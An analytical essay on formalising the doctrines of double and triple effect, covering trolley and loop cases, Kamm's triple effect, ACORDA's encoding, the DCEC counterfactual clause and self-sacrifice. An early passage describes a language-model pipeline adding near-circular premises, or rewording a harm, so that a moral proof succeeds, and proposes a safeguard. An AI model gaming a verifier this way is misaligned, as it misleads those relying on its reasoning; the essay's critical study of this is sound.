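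Farjami and colleagues ran 103 cases through two language models and four logics. In 47 of the cases, the reasoning was typical of bioethics, such as resolving a conflict between two principles. The best combination was GPT-4o with KD, a simple logic of obligation in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. It produced a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). The other model was an early DeepSeek model, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

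The pipeline produced fewer malformed formulae with first-order logic, but also fewer successful proofs. Syntax errors were especially common in the two more elaborate logics of obligation, and DCEC, which has operators for knowledge, belief and intention, could well be even harder for a model to write.

The revision step makes the success rate hard to interpret. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to treat him. When the first attempt in KD failed, GPT-4o added a premise saying, roughly, that you ought to treat if the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. This is close to the conclusion. A proof that uses it can be valid, but most of the moral reasoning is now in a premise that the model added to make the proof work.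 Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether a human reasoner would find such revisions the most natural.

The same procedure would be risky for double effect. If a model had to complete a proof that pushing P3 is permissible, it could describe the harm as struck_by(P3, trolley) instead of dead(P3), which is enough for the push to satisfy F4. A pipeline that revises the formulae until the proof succeeds would favour such changes of wording. One safeguard would be to settle the formulae before giving the model a verdict to prove, and then run the prover on both the verdict and its negation.

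De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, avoided the problem of endless searches by using a much simpler logic. The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted moral dilemmas with no easy compromise, which they would use to train a language model to argue. A larger model extracted candidates from four classic works of literature. For each one it wrote a formula P for the situation and formulae D₁ and D₂ for two competing duties, all in Boolean logic, which has only true-or-false statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A solver called Z3 then ran three tests:

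1. P and D₁ can be true together.
2. P and D₂ can be true together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Like F3b, the first two tests require something to be unprovable. P and D₁ can be true together exactly when P does not prove that D₁ is false. Z3 can settle this conclusively because a Boolean formula has finitely many combinations of true and false to check. However, Boolean formulas have no variables for people or times and no operators for what anyone believes or intends.

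A conclusive answer about the formulae may still be wrong about the story. If the language model writes D₂ as the negation of D₁, the pair passes all three tests as long as P neither proves nor refutes D₁, but the character in the novel might have been able to fulfil both duties.

Someone therefore needs to compare the formulae with the situation they describe. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) includes this step in a prototype for planning robots' actions. An expert describes the task and chooses general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific rules from these principles, and the expert can review and rank the rules before a planner applies them. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), on translation into logic more generally, also warns against treating its method as a replacement for human-verified reasoning in real applications.

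For double effect, the reviewer would have to check the agent's intentions as well as the duties and the physical facts. None of the four logics that Farjami and colleagues tested has an operator for intention, and a written case may not state what the agent intends. A language model that translates the case into DCEC would have to supply any missing intentions itself, and if it left out a harmful one, the omission would not cause the proof to fail.

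## Triple effect and the loop case

The 2017 conditions forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case, because the rescue works only if the man on the side track stops the trolley. Thomson thought that the bystander may divert it. Otsuka reports in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008) that most moral philosophers who have given an opinion agree with her. A defender of double effect can reject this judgement and hold that the extra track matters, because it turns the man's death from a side effect into a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm accepted the judgement and revised the doctrine.

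In Thomson's original layout, if the five were absent, the trolley would come round the loop the other way and hit the one man from behind, so the five protect him just as he protects them. Michael Costa argued that this partly explains why diverting seems permissible. To exclude that explanation, Otsuka stipulates that without the five the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main track.

### Acting because a harm will occur

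Kamm set out her revision in *The Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2000) and developed it in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). She also argued in the earlier work that someone can rationally pursue an end without intending the means to it. The step-by-step account of her argument below follows Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), which is also one of the main criticisms of her argument.

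In her central example, you want to give a party to have fun, but it will leave a big mess, and you would not give it if you had to clean up alone. You foresee that your friends will feel indebted to you and will help clean up. You therefore give the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Having fun is your primary reason, and your friends' help is a secondary reason, which removes an objection to acting on the primary one.

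Kamm finds the same structure in the loop case. The trolley is initially approaching the five from the front, and diverting it removes that threat. Diverting it also creates a new threat, because the trolley will now come round the loop and approach them from behind. Hitting the man on the side track will stop it before it reaches them. The bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him, so the bystander does not intend the harm. This reasoning does not excuse someone who pushes a man off the footbridge, because there the man's body stops the original threat.

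A common test for intention gives a different answer. Under this test, you intend an effect if you would refuse to act unless your act had that effect. The bystander would not divert the trolley if nobody were on the loop, so the test implies that the bystander intends to hit the man. Kamm replies that the party's host would also cancel if the guests were not going to feel indebted. Since the host does not intend their indebtedness, she concludes that the test is wrong.

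She relies instead on conditions from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention. As she interprets them, a person who intends a result:

- looks for ways to bring it about;
- tries another way if the first one fails;
- drops any plan that conflicts with it.

The bystander in the loop case need not do any of these things. He only notices that diverting the trolley will make it hit the man, and does not look for ways of hitting him. Nor does he have to persist. Kamm imagines that the diverted trolley will jump over the man and continue towards the five unless the bystander gives it an extra push. Giving the push would show that he intends to hit the man, but he can divert the trolley without being willing to give the push.

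The bystander could also consistently divert the trolley and then try to pull the man off the track. If the attempt fails, the man's death saves the five. If it succeeds, the five die, but they are no worse off than if the bystander had done nothing, and they had some chance of survival.

### A new threat or the old one?

Otsuka agrees with Kamm that the host does not give the party in order to have the guests clean up, because nobody does something in order to reduce the bad consequences of doing that very thing. But Otsuka denies that the loop case is similar. A party without helpful guests would still be fun, although the mess would make it not worth having, whereas diverting the trolley without the man on the side track would neither remove nor reduce the threat to the five.

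Liao reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the bystander wants. Being hit from behind is as lethal as being hit from the front, and could even happen sooner, so it is implausible that anyone would aim to prevent a collision from only one direction. The bystander wants to prevent the trolley from hitting the five at all, and hitting the man is a means to that.

Pruss (2022) agrees that preventing a hit from the front is not a worthy aim unless the five will also not be hit from elsewhere. He still finds a theological use for triple effect. God can allow Adam and Eve to exercise their free will because free will is good in itself, even if nothing further comes of it. The possibility of sin counts against allowing it, but the great goods that will follow overcome that objection. As with the party, the original aim has some value of its own, unlike the bystander's supposed aim in the loop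 case.

Kamm uses another case to defend dividing the danger into two threats. The diverted trolley stops on the side track but presses a button that starts a wagon, which heads for the five until it hits the man. The wagon is clearly a second object, and Kamm considers this case morally the same as the loop. Otsuka's objection applies equally here, because without the man the diversion would not lessen the danger to the five.

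Liao also argues that Bratman's conditions, as Kamm uses them, are too demanding. Suppose that your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts at a party. You know, but he does not, that the tray contains nuts to which he is deathly allergic. You had no plan to kill him and had not looked for ways to do it, and you would not try anything else if he declined the nuts, but you pass the tray. You clearly intend his death, so neither looking for means to an end nor persisting in pursuit of it can be necessary for intending it.

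It is also hard to permit the loop diversion without permitting acts that resemble the push. Derek Parfit suggested a loop that is empty when the bystander diverts the trolley. On its way round, the trolley hits a lever, which drops someone from a bridge onto the track ahead, and that person's body stops it. Parfit reported that Kamm also considered this diversion permissible. John Martin Fischer suggested replacing the switch that sends the trolley sideways with a ramp that sends it up towards the victim. Otsuka agrees with Fischer that the direction cannot matter morally. He doubts that anyone will find a principle that separates the looping cases from the footbridge, because he thinks Kamm's own writings contain the material to refute every attempt published so far.

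Kamm herself had reservations about triple effect. Otsuka notes that *Intricate Ethics* raises several problems for it, and that Kamm later tries to restate its distinctions without referring to anyone's state of mind. Such a restatement would suit a program that has no access to intentions, but Otsuka finds it unclear how the restated principles would classify the looping cases.

### Does the distinction matter morally?

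Even if the bystander acts because the man will be hit, and not in order to hit him, the bystander may still be using the man. In Liao's example, you invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company. You would not go if you had to pay, but you foresee that he will be so pleased to be invited that he will insist on paying. You take advantage of him even though you do not arrange the dinner to get his money, and it would be more respectful to say openly what you expect.

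Kamm argues that the bystander does not treat the man as available for his purposes, because the bystander may refuse to do anything further to the man, such as giving the trolley an extra push. Liao answers with a second version of the dinner example. You decide to pick up the bill when it comes, to say nothing about its size, and to refuse your friend's first offers to pay. You now risk having to pay, but you are still counting on your friend to do so.

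Kamm also says that the guests in the party case only remove a threat that they present, since the mess is theirs. This reply does not apply to the loop case, because the man on the side track did not create the danger that his body removes and, unlike the guests, he gains nothing from the plan.

Liao mentions that Quinn's version of double effect might also permit the diversion. It allows an agent to use someone if the benefit is large enough, and saving five might be enough in the loop case. A defender of this view would have to explain why saving five is not enough in the footbridge case, where the numbers are the same.

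### How people judge the loop case

Philosophers' agreement about the loop case would count for more if other people shared it. Hauser and colleagues asked participants in their online experiment about the switch, footbridge, loop and man-in-front cases. In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked about the first three. The table gives the percentages of participants who approved of sacrificing the one person. The figures from Awad and colleagues are averages across countries.

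| Case | Hauser and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 81% |
| Man-in-front | 72% | – |
| Loop | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 12% | 51% |

The loop case falls between the switch and the footbridge in both studies. Otsuka cites a survey from Hauser's book *Moral Minds* that shows the same order, with about 90% permitting the switch, an even split on the loop, and about 90% rejecting the push. Neither doctrine predicts an even split, since double effect forbids the loop diversion and triple effect permits it.

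The comparison with the man-in-front case is more informative, because the two cases were written to differ only in whether the man's death is a means. Triple effect permits both diversions, so it can't explain the gap of 16 percentage points between them. Double effect can, but the gap is small compared with the 73 points between the switch and the footbridge. The means condition seems to affect people's judgements, but most of that larger difference must come from something else, such as the physical contact involved in pushing a man.

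The results from Awad and colleagues are more favorable to Kamm, since approval of the loop diversion is only nine percentage points below approval of the switch. But their participants were far more willing to push the man than Hauser's were, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Both studies relied on people who chose to visit a website.

These figures also weaken the match between ACORDA's double-effect program and public opinion. Pereira and Saptawijaya relied on Mikhail's summary, which lists the loop diversion as impermissible, but in Hauser's figures a small majority considers it permissible.

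Even a close match would not show that people apply the doctrine. Fitzpatrick (2014) writes in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* that researchers who think ordinary people unconsciously follow a version of it have said surprisingly little about its central distinction.

### ACORDA's version of triple effect

Pereira and Saptawijaya tested triple effect on a variant of the loop case designed for the purpose. Either a heavy man is already standing on the side track, or the track is empty. If it is empty, the bystander can throw the switch and then shove a heavy man onto the loop, where the trolley will hit him. The important rules, with conditions on the left, are:

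```
man_stand_sidetrack ∧ turn_side  →  end(save_men, standing_hitting)
place_man_sidetrack ∧ turn_side  →  end(save_men, placing_hitting)
end(save_men, placing_hitting)   →  intentional_killing
```

The last rule replaces the double-effect rule, under which every ending labelled `i_kill` was an intentional killing. Throwing the switch towards a man who is already there produces the label `standing_hitting`, which the program does not prohibit. Shoving a man onto an empty loop produces `placing_hitting`, and the integrity constraint removes that option. This leaves four combinations:

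| Side track | Action | Result | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man already there | Watch | The five die | Removed |
| Man already there | Throw the switch | The man dies | Kept |
| Empty | Watch | The five die | Kept |
| Empty | Throw the switch only | The five die | Removed |

The preference rule that Pereira and Saptawijaya print for the trolley cases checks for the label `ni_kill`, which this program never produces. They presumably wrote a different rule for this variant.

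Pereira and Saptawijaya justify treating the two killings differently by what ACORDA has to assume in each case. If the man is already on the track, the system assumes only that the bystander throws the switch, and the rescue follows. If the track is empty, the system must also assume a shove, whose only purpose is to put a man in the trolley's way. They take the bystander to be acting because of the killing in the first case and in order to bring it about in the second.

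The encoding captures part of Kamm's idea, since someone who goes out of his way to put a man on the track seems to intend that the trolley hit him. But the program tests who put the man there, and a bystander can intend the hit without having done so. In Kamm's extra-push case, the man is already on the track when the bystander speeds up the trolley to make sure that it hits him. Unless the modeller adds another label, the killing counts as `standing_hitting` and the program permits it, although Kamm says that this bystander intends the hit. The program would also permit a bystander to throw the switch in order to kill an enemy who was already standing on the track.

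The footbridge case also requires extra work. Pereira and Saptawijaya state that triple effect forbids the push, as double effect does, but they ran the triple-effect rule only on the loop variant. Their footbridge program labels the killing `i_kill(1)`, which the triple-effect rule does not mention. If a modeller replaced the double-effect rule with the triple-effect rule, the program would no longer forbid pushing the man. To forbid it, the modeller would have to relabel the push as a placing.

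### Triple effect in the 2017 paper

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord devote one short paragraph to triple effect and give no formula for it. They explain that Kamm proposed it for cases such as the loop, where most philosophers permit an act that uses harm as a means. On their account, triple effect allows such an act as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. They add that their version of double effect "subsumes" it through C4, the condition that harm must not be a means.

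The natural way to write this down is to keep the other conditions and drop F4:

```
DTE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)  ⇔  F1 ∧ F2 ∧ F3
```

Any act that satisfies all four conditions of double effect also satisfies these three conditions of triple effect, so "subsumes" is correct in that sense. The reverse does not hold, and a program that checks F1 to F4 still rejects the loop diversion. Triple effect is the more permissive doctrine, although the paper's abstract lists it among the "increasingly stronger versions" of double effect. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* repeats this description.

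The more serious problem is the footbridge. In the 2017 tests, the push failed F4 and passed everything else, so under this definition it complies with triple effect:

| Act | F1 to F4 | F1 to F3 | Kamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Diverting in the loop case | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Pushing the man | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

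(The loop row assumes that the diversion would satisfy F1, F2 and F3 on the same terms as the push, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate it.)

Dropping F4 gives Kamm's verdict on the loop case but loses the verdict that the doctrine was supposed to preserve. Without F4, the doctrine forbids only harm that is explicitly intended, and Γ records the aim of saving P1 and P2 but no intention about the means. An agent may therefore use anyone as a means unless Γ states that the agent intends the harm.

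In their conclusion, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim "the first computational simulations of the doctrine". The phrase comes right after a mention of triple effect, so it could refer to either doctrine, but the claim is wrong either way. Pereira and Saptawijaya had already run double effect on all six of their trolley cases, and triple effect on the loop variant. The 2017 paper cites two later works by Pereira and Saptawijaya, but not the one describing those runs. It also cites the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues as an implementation of double effect.

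The two simulations could not have tested triple effect, because they covered only the switch and the footbridge, the first two of the four cases that Hauser and colleagues describe in detail. The third is the loop, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves name as the kind of case that triple effect was meant to handle. It is more defensible to claim only that they ran the trolley cases in a logic with an explicit intention operator, which ACORDA did not have.

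The same research group returned to the subject a year later in *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect*, a seven-page paper by Peveler, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord that is included in the RAIR Lab's publication list. It appeared in *Hybrid Worlds*, the proceedings of an August 2018 robot-ethics conference at Rensselaer, edited by Bringsjord, Tokhi and colleagues (2018). The word "toward" in the title suggests that the group considered the 2017 treatment incomplete. A full repair would need a rule about intended means that forbids the push and permits the loop diversion.

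### Making agents intend their means

The obvious candidate is the rule that an agent who intends an end also intends any effect of the act that is a means to it. This rule would make the push fail F3b. A version limited to means the agent knows about is enough here.

Suppose, as before, that the trolley would come round the loop and kill P1 at time 11 if P3 were not there. In both the loop and the footbridge case, P3 is dead at time 6 and P1 is still alive at time 12. The means operator classifies P3's death as a means to P1's survival in both. The derivation is therefore the same for the two acts:

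```
1.  I(a, t, ¬Holds(dead(P1), 12))                            from the duty to save P1 and P2
2.  K(a, t, ▷(Holds(dead(P3), 6), ¬Holds(dead(P1), 12)))     known from Γ
3.  I(a, t, Holds(dead(P3), 6))                              from 1 and 2
```

Line 3 is an intention to bring about a harm, so both acts fail F3b. The push is forbidden again, but so is the loop diversion, which Kamm devised triple effect to permit. This is expected, because the rule contradicts her claim that a rational agent need not intend the means to her end.

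The rule does not make F4 completely redundant, because F4 covers every good effect up to the horizon, while the rule covers only those that the agent intends. The difference matters in an ordinary switch case where P3's heart will go to a dying patient whom the bystander has never heard of. Deleting P3 from Γ leaves the patient without a heart, so P3's death counts as a means to the patient's survival, and throwing the switch fails F4. If the rule replaces F4, the act passes, because the bystander intends only to save P1 and P2. This result is better than F4's, but it does not help with the loop.

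One way to separate the loop from the footbridge is to borrow ACORDA's idea. The modeller could restrict the rule to cases where the agent's act puts the victim in the trolley's way:

```
initiates(action(a, α), position(P3, track, n), t)
```

Pushing P3 changes his position and diverting the trolley does not, so under this extra condition only the agent who pushes him intends his death. Like ACORDA, the restricted rule handles the extra push poorly, which moves the trolley but not the man. Its verdict on Parfit's lever depends on whether the modeller counts indirect effects under *initiates*, because the switch starts the victim's fall only by way of the trolley and the lever.

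Another way is to keep the general rule and change the description of the danger, as Kamm does. Instead of the single fluent dead(P1), the modeller could use two:

```
killed_from_front(P1)
killed_from_behind(P1)
```

The bystander at the loop then intends only that nobody be killed from the front. If we delete P3 from Γ, the trolley still turns onto the side track and kills nobody from the front, although it later kills P1 and P2 from behind. P3's death is not a means to what the bystander intends, so the rule does not imply that he intends it. In the footbridge case, deleting P3 removes the push, and the trolley kills P1 from the front. P3's death is therefore a means to the intended good, and the push fails F3b.

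This description also handles the harder cases. The only benefit of the extra push is that it prevents the trolley from coming round behind P1 and P2. F3a requires the agent to intend a good effect of the act, so whoever gives the push must intend that benefit, and hitting P3 is a means to it. The push is therefore forbidden, as is shoving a man onto an empty loop. Parfit's lever needs no further act after the switch, so the diversion is permitted, as Kamm thinks it should be.

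| Act | Triple effect | General rule | Rule restricted to placing | General rule with two fluents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Diverting towards a man already on the loop | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Shoving a man onto an empty loop | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Giving the trolley an extra push | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
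| Diverting towards Parfit's lever | permitted | forbidden | depends on encoding | permitted |

The version with two fluents matches triple effect in every row, but it works only if the agent's intention is limited to the frontal collision. In the 2017 theory, the agent's intention comes from a duty that P1 and P2 never be dead. If Γ still includes that duty, the agent also intends that they not be killed from behind, and the derivation above again holds for the loop.

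To get Kamm's verdict, the modeller therefore has to replace the duty to keep two people alive with a duty to stop a trolley from killing them from the front. Liao objects that nobody has that aim. A bystander could fulfil such a duty by diverting the trolley onto an empty loop, and both people would still die moments later.

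## The counterfactual clause and self-sacrifice, 2017 to 2019

Clause C5 requires an agent whose act has bad effects to prefer a situation in which the act would be unnecessary. A bystander who throws the switch to save P1 and P2, for example, must wish that the trolley had never threatened them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord included the clause because people normally appeal to double effect in predicaments they would rather avoid. They gave no formula for it in their first paper because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is computationally hard.

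They also argued that the counterfactual clause, C5, has to be listed separately, because the other clauses do not cover what would happen in other circumstances and so C5 may not follow from them. This shows that C5 is independent of the other clauses, but not that an act must satisfy it to be permissible.

### From necessity to reluctance

To justify C5, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a condition that Khatchadourian proposed in *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?* (1988). It concerns the agent's options and does not mention the agent's wishes. On the best evidence available, the act must be "absolutely necessary" for the good end, and no other practicable means may do less harm. Under this condition, a pilot who could destroy a munitions factory at another hour, when fewer civilians would die, must wait until then.

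C5 conflates this requirement with a different one. It treats the act's unavoidability as a consequence of the agent's preference not to have to act, but either can hold without the other. A bystander may sincerely regret diverting the trolley towards P3 even though a third, empty track was available. Another may divert it because there is no other way to save P1 and P2, and feel no regret.

In *Counterfactual Conditionals*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord split the clause in two:

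- **C5a.** The agent desires that the current situation be different.
- **C5b.** The agent believes that in a different situation it would not perform the act.

Both parts concern the agent's attitude and do not require choosing the least harmful option, so the regretful bystander who ignores the empty track can satisfy them.

The formulae required some changes to DCEC. The later paper treats a situation as an object instead of a formula, so the language can now quantify over situations. A new fluent, in(a, σ), places agent a in situation σ. The desire operator D, which originally applied to a single fluent, now accepts any formula. In slightly simplified notation, the two conditions are:

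```
C5a:   B(a, t, Holds(in(a, σ), t))  ∧  D(a, t, Θ)

C5b:   B(a, t, Θ ↪ ¬happens(action(a, α_D), t + 1))

Θ  =   ∃ρ [ Holds(in(a, ρ), t)
            ∧ ¬O(a, t, ρ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
            ∧ α starts no bad fluent and ends no good one ]
```

Θ describes a situation ρ with at least one act α that is not forbidden and has no bad effects. The act under examination is α_D, and the hooked arrow means "if this were so, that would be so".

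Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain that ρ must differ from σ, but the formula does not include this requirement. Without it, the trolley situation itself fits the description, because the bystander could tie a shoelace, which is not forbidden and has no bad effects. The agent would then already have what it is supposed to desire. They describe the formula as a first attempt and expect others to refine it.

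### Defining a counterfactual by proof

The ordinary "if … then" of logic cannot express C5b, because such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. While P1 and P2 are in danger, both "if nobody were in danger, I would throw the switch" and "if nobody were in danger, I would not throw it" would count as true.

Many philosophers define counterfactuals by looking at the possible world most similar to ours in which the first part is true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds here, as they do for belief and knowledge, and use provability instead:

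```
Γ ⊢ φ ↪ ψ   iff   φ contradicts itself, or there is a subset Γ′ of Γ such that
                  Γ′ + φ is consistent   and   Γ′ + φ ⊢ ψ
```

To test the counterfactual "if φ were true, ψ would be true", the reasoner keeps only a subset of its premises, adds φ, and tries to prove ψ. If the counterfactual is an agent's belief, the subset comes from that agent's beliefs.

The paper does not print its proof for the switch case, but three beliefs are enough to show how the definition works. Let *calm* stand for Θ, and *throw* for the statement that the bystander throws the switch at time 3:

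```
b₁   ¬calm             this is a dilemma
b₂   throw             I am going to throw the switch
b₃   calm → ¬throw     outside a dilemma, I do nothing harmful
```

The third belief reflects an assumption in the paper that agents perform only permitted acts and, outside a dilemma, choose acts with only good effects. The reasoner now adds *calm* to each possible selection of beliefs:

| Beliefs kept | Consistent with *calm*? | What follows about the switch |
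|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Nothing |
| b₂ | Yes | The bystander throws it |
| b₃ | Yes | The bystander does not throw it |
| b₂ and b₃ | No | – |
| Any selection with b₁ | No | – |

If we keep only b₃, we can prove calm ↪ ¬throw, so the bystander satisfies C5b. But if we keep only b₂, we can prove calm ↪ throw. Because the definition requires only one suitable subset, the bystander believes both that it would throw the switch in a calmer situation and that it would not.

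Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state, without proof, that two counterfactuals with the same antecedent can be combined. For example, if going to the doctor would have made you well and would have made you happy, then it would have made you well and happy. Their definition does not support this rule. The two results about the switch, calm ↪ throw and calm ↪ ¬throw, would combine to give calm ↪ (throw ∧ ¬throw), but no consistent set of formulas can prove throw ∧ ¬throw.

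One possible repair is to require every largest consistent subset to agree. Here the largest subsets, {b₂} and {b₃}, disagree, so neither counterfactual would be provable and C5b would fail. A better repair would rank the formulae so that the reasoner gives up particular facts before general rules. The reasoner would then keep b₃ and prove only that the bystander would not throw the switch, but the modeller would have to supply the ranking.

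The properties the paper proves depend on the assumption that new premises never remove a conclusion, so they may not hold in the non-monotonic event calculus used for the trolley cases.

### The data set and running times

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that they derived both parts of C5 for the dilemmas in their first paper. Like F3, C5 therefore fails to distinguish throwing the switch from pushing P3. The derivations use axioms about situations and assumptions about how agents in general behave. None of the published inference rules has a desire as its conclusion, so the desire in C5a must come from one of the assumptions. The result therefore cannot show whether a particular agent is reluctant.

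Proving C5a took about 0.78 seconds and proving C5b took about 8.4 seconds. The total is more than twice the 4.2 seconds reported for all the simulations and other checks in the two original trolley cases.

The extra time comes from searching through subsets of the theory. A theory with 39 formulae, the size of the original switch case, has about 550 billion subsets, and in the worst case the program has to try them all. It also has to decide whether each subset is consistent with φ. Because first-order logic is undecidable, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let the prover look for a contradiction until a time limit and treat the set as consistent if it finds none. An inconsistent set proves everything, so if the limit is too short, the program may accept a false counterfactual, which favours the agent, as stopping early does with F3b.

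They also built a data set of 16 problems, each with 2 to 15 premises that together prove some statement φ false. For each problem, the program tried to prove a reasonable counterfactual from φ, an ordinary conditional from φ to a contradiction, and a counterfactual from φ to a contradiction. It should prove the first two and fail to prove the third.

| Conditional | Mean time | Shortest | Longest |
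|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable counterfactual | 2.496 s | 0.449 s | 11.14 s |
| Ordinary conditional to a contradiction | 0.169 s | 0.089 s | 0.341 s |
| Counterfactual to a contradiction | 19.7 s | 1.93 s | 120.67 s |

One problem has the premises that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The program proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, by keeping the general rule and dropping the fact about Socrates. By the same definition, it could drop the rule, keep the fact, and prove that an immortal Socrates would still be human. The three kinds of test cannot detect this because none of them has the program try to prove the opposite of the reasonable counterfactual. The labels "true" and "false" also come from the theory under test, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped to collect human judgements later.

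### Does double effect need C5?

Neither Mangan's four conditions nor those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* require the agent to wish for a different situation. It is hard to see why permission should depend on such a wish. Suppose an experienced signalman diverts the trolley to save P1 and P2 but has no feelings about the predicament. We might think him cold, but he had the same reasons for acting as a distressed bystander, and it would be absurd to tell him to let two people die because he isn't upset.

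Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a 2014 experiment by Migliore and colleagues, in which people took longer to produce counterfactual answers about moral situations than about others. This suggests that people think about alternatives when they face a moral problem, but it does not show that they must wish for an alternative before they may act.

Reluctance may still matter indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents who regret causing harm will tend to minimise it, and suggests that the effort to minimise harm could be a separate condition. This condition would be close to Khatchadourian's and would apply equally to the calm signalman.

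In the article cited as the justification for C5, Khatchadourian uses his condition to argue that the doctrine of double effect is superfluous. In his view, the doctrine permits needless harm without the condition, but adding it means that the agent's intention makes no difference. For example, if a pregnant woman's life is in danger and the only options are to end the pregnancy or continue it, the agent has to compare the two lives, just as a consequentialist would.

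Keenan replied in *Taking Aim at the Principle of Double Effect* (1988) that Khatchadourian had left out the traditional requirement that the act not already be prohibited. Keenan gives the example of a doctor who can treat a pregnant patient either by removing the fetus, which preserves her fertility, or by removing the uterus with the fetus inside. The first option does less harm, but Catholic teaching prohibits it as a direct abortion, while double effect permits the second. The doctrine can therefore recommend the more harmful option, so it is not only a rule for minimising harm.

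Keenan concludes that the necessity condition needs to be restricted. In the formal version, the act should be compared only with alternatives that are themselves acceptable:

```
∀β [ Action(a, β, σ, t)  ∧  β secures the same good  ∧  β meets F1 and F4
        →  β does at least as much harm as α ]
```

Action(a, β, σ, t), a predicate from the later 2017 paper, means that β is available to the agent. Suppose that diverting a trolley would save five people and kill two, while pushing a man off a footbridge would save the same five and kill only him. Without the restriction, the formula would forbid the diversion because the push does less harm. The restriction excludes the push from the comparison because it fails F4. The formula also forbids diverting the trolley towards P3 when there is an empty track, and it needs no operator for desire or belief. The event-calculus simulation could compare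 the available acts by running each in turn.

Keenan also quotes a manual by the theologian Hieronymus Noldin that contains the restriction F1 needs to avoid circularity. Noldin allows an act if it is good or indifferent, or at least if the reason for prohibiting it is not precisely to prevent the bad effect.

### When the agent bears the harm

Suppose the bystander on the footbridge is heavy enough to stop the trolley and jumps in front of it to save P1 and P2. The 2017 conditions forbid this, though many people would admire it. The harm is dead(a), where a is the bystander. Deleting every formula that mentions a removes the jump, and the trolley kills P1 and P2. The bystander's death therefore counts as a means, and the jump fails F4 just as pushing P3 does. F4 also forbids giving a kidney to a dying patient, since the patient's survival depends on the donor.

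A second problem is that the jump fails F2 when only P1 is in danger. The repaired formula gives it a net benefit of (H − 3) − (H − 2) = −1, because the bystander dies one step before P1 would have. A parent who died this way to save her child would fail F2 at any horizon that includes both her death and the one she prevented.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote about self-sacrifice with Rikhiya Ghosh and Matthew Peveler in a 2017 conference paper that became a book chapter in 2019, according to the RAIR Lab's publication list. They argued that double effect does not fully account for what people do when they can sacrifice themselves, and extended their formal model to cover such cases. They left out C5, saying that standard treatments of double effect usually exclude it.

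The 2017 conditions have trouble with self-sacrifice because they do not distinguish between people. The later 2017 paper defines the utility of a fluent as its total value for all agents at all times, which does not record who bears the harm. Yet consent seems to matter, because if the wrong in the footbridge case lies in using P3, someone who chooses to jump does not commit that wrong.

A modeller could represent this difference by giving the utility function another argument, so that μ(b, f, y) is the value of fluent f to person b at time y. Two conditions would then change:

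```
F2′   The net benefit to everyone except a is greater than γ.
F4′   No harm to anyone except a is a means to a good effect.
```

F3b would need the same exception, since the bystander may intend to be hit. The jump would then be permitted, but pushing P3 would still fail F4′.

F2′ is too permissive because it leaves out the agent's death. It would permit an agent to die to save a stranger's bicycle, provided the bicycle is worth more than γ. A compromise would count the agent's own losses at a fraction w of their full value. At H = 10, jumping to save P1 alone prevents seven steps of death and causes eight for the jumper. With γ = 0.5, the jump passes if 7 − 8w > 0.5, so w must be less than about 0.81.

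These conditions still do not separate self-sacrifice from an accident. A person who wanders onto the track while trying to warn P1 and P2, unaware of the trolley's path, may save them without choosing to die. The modeller could require the agent to know about the harm:

```
K(a, t, Holds(dead(a), y))
```

Even this may be too weak for an agent that does not know its own name. A robot called unit 7 might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without realising that it is unit 7. The formula would then be true of a robot that has not knowingly accepted its own destruction. DCEC would need a special term for "myself" that the agent cannot fail to apply to itself.

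Self-sacrifice also complicates the rule about choosing the least harmful option. Suppose the bystander can save P1 and P2 either by diverting the trolley towards P3 or by jumping. If harm to the agent doesn't count, jumping is harmless, so the rule forbids the diversion and the bystander has to jump to save them. This goes much further than Michael Walzer's view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that agents should accept some extra risk or burden to reduce the harm they do to others.

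Counting the bystander's death in full reverses the result. The bystander would die at time 3 and P3 at time 6, so jumping causes three more steps of death than it prevents, and the rule forbids it. If deaths count only at the horizon, the two options tie, and the bystander may choose either.

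## Applying the conditions to planners and reward-maximising systems

In the trolley tests, the modeller wrote both the railway and the agent's duties in DCEC. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to check systems that other people had built with other methods, such as planners, Bayesian networks and deep neural networks. They propose adding a double-effect layer on top of the existing system. They compare this layer to a software verifier, which examines a program before or while it runs, without rewriting it.

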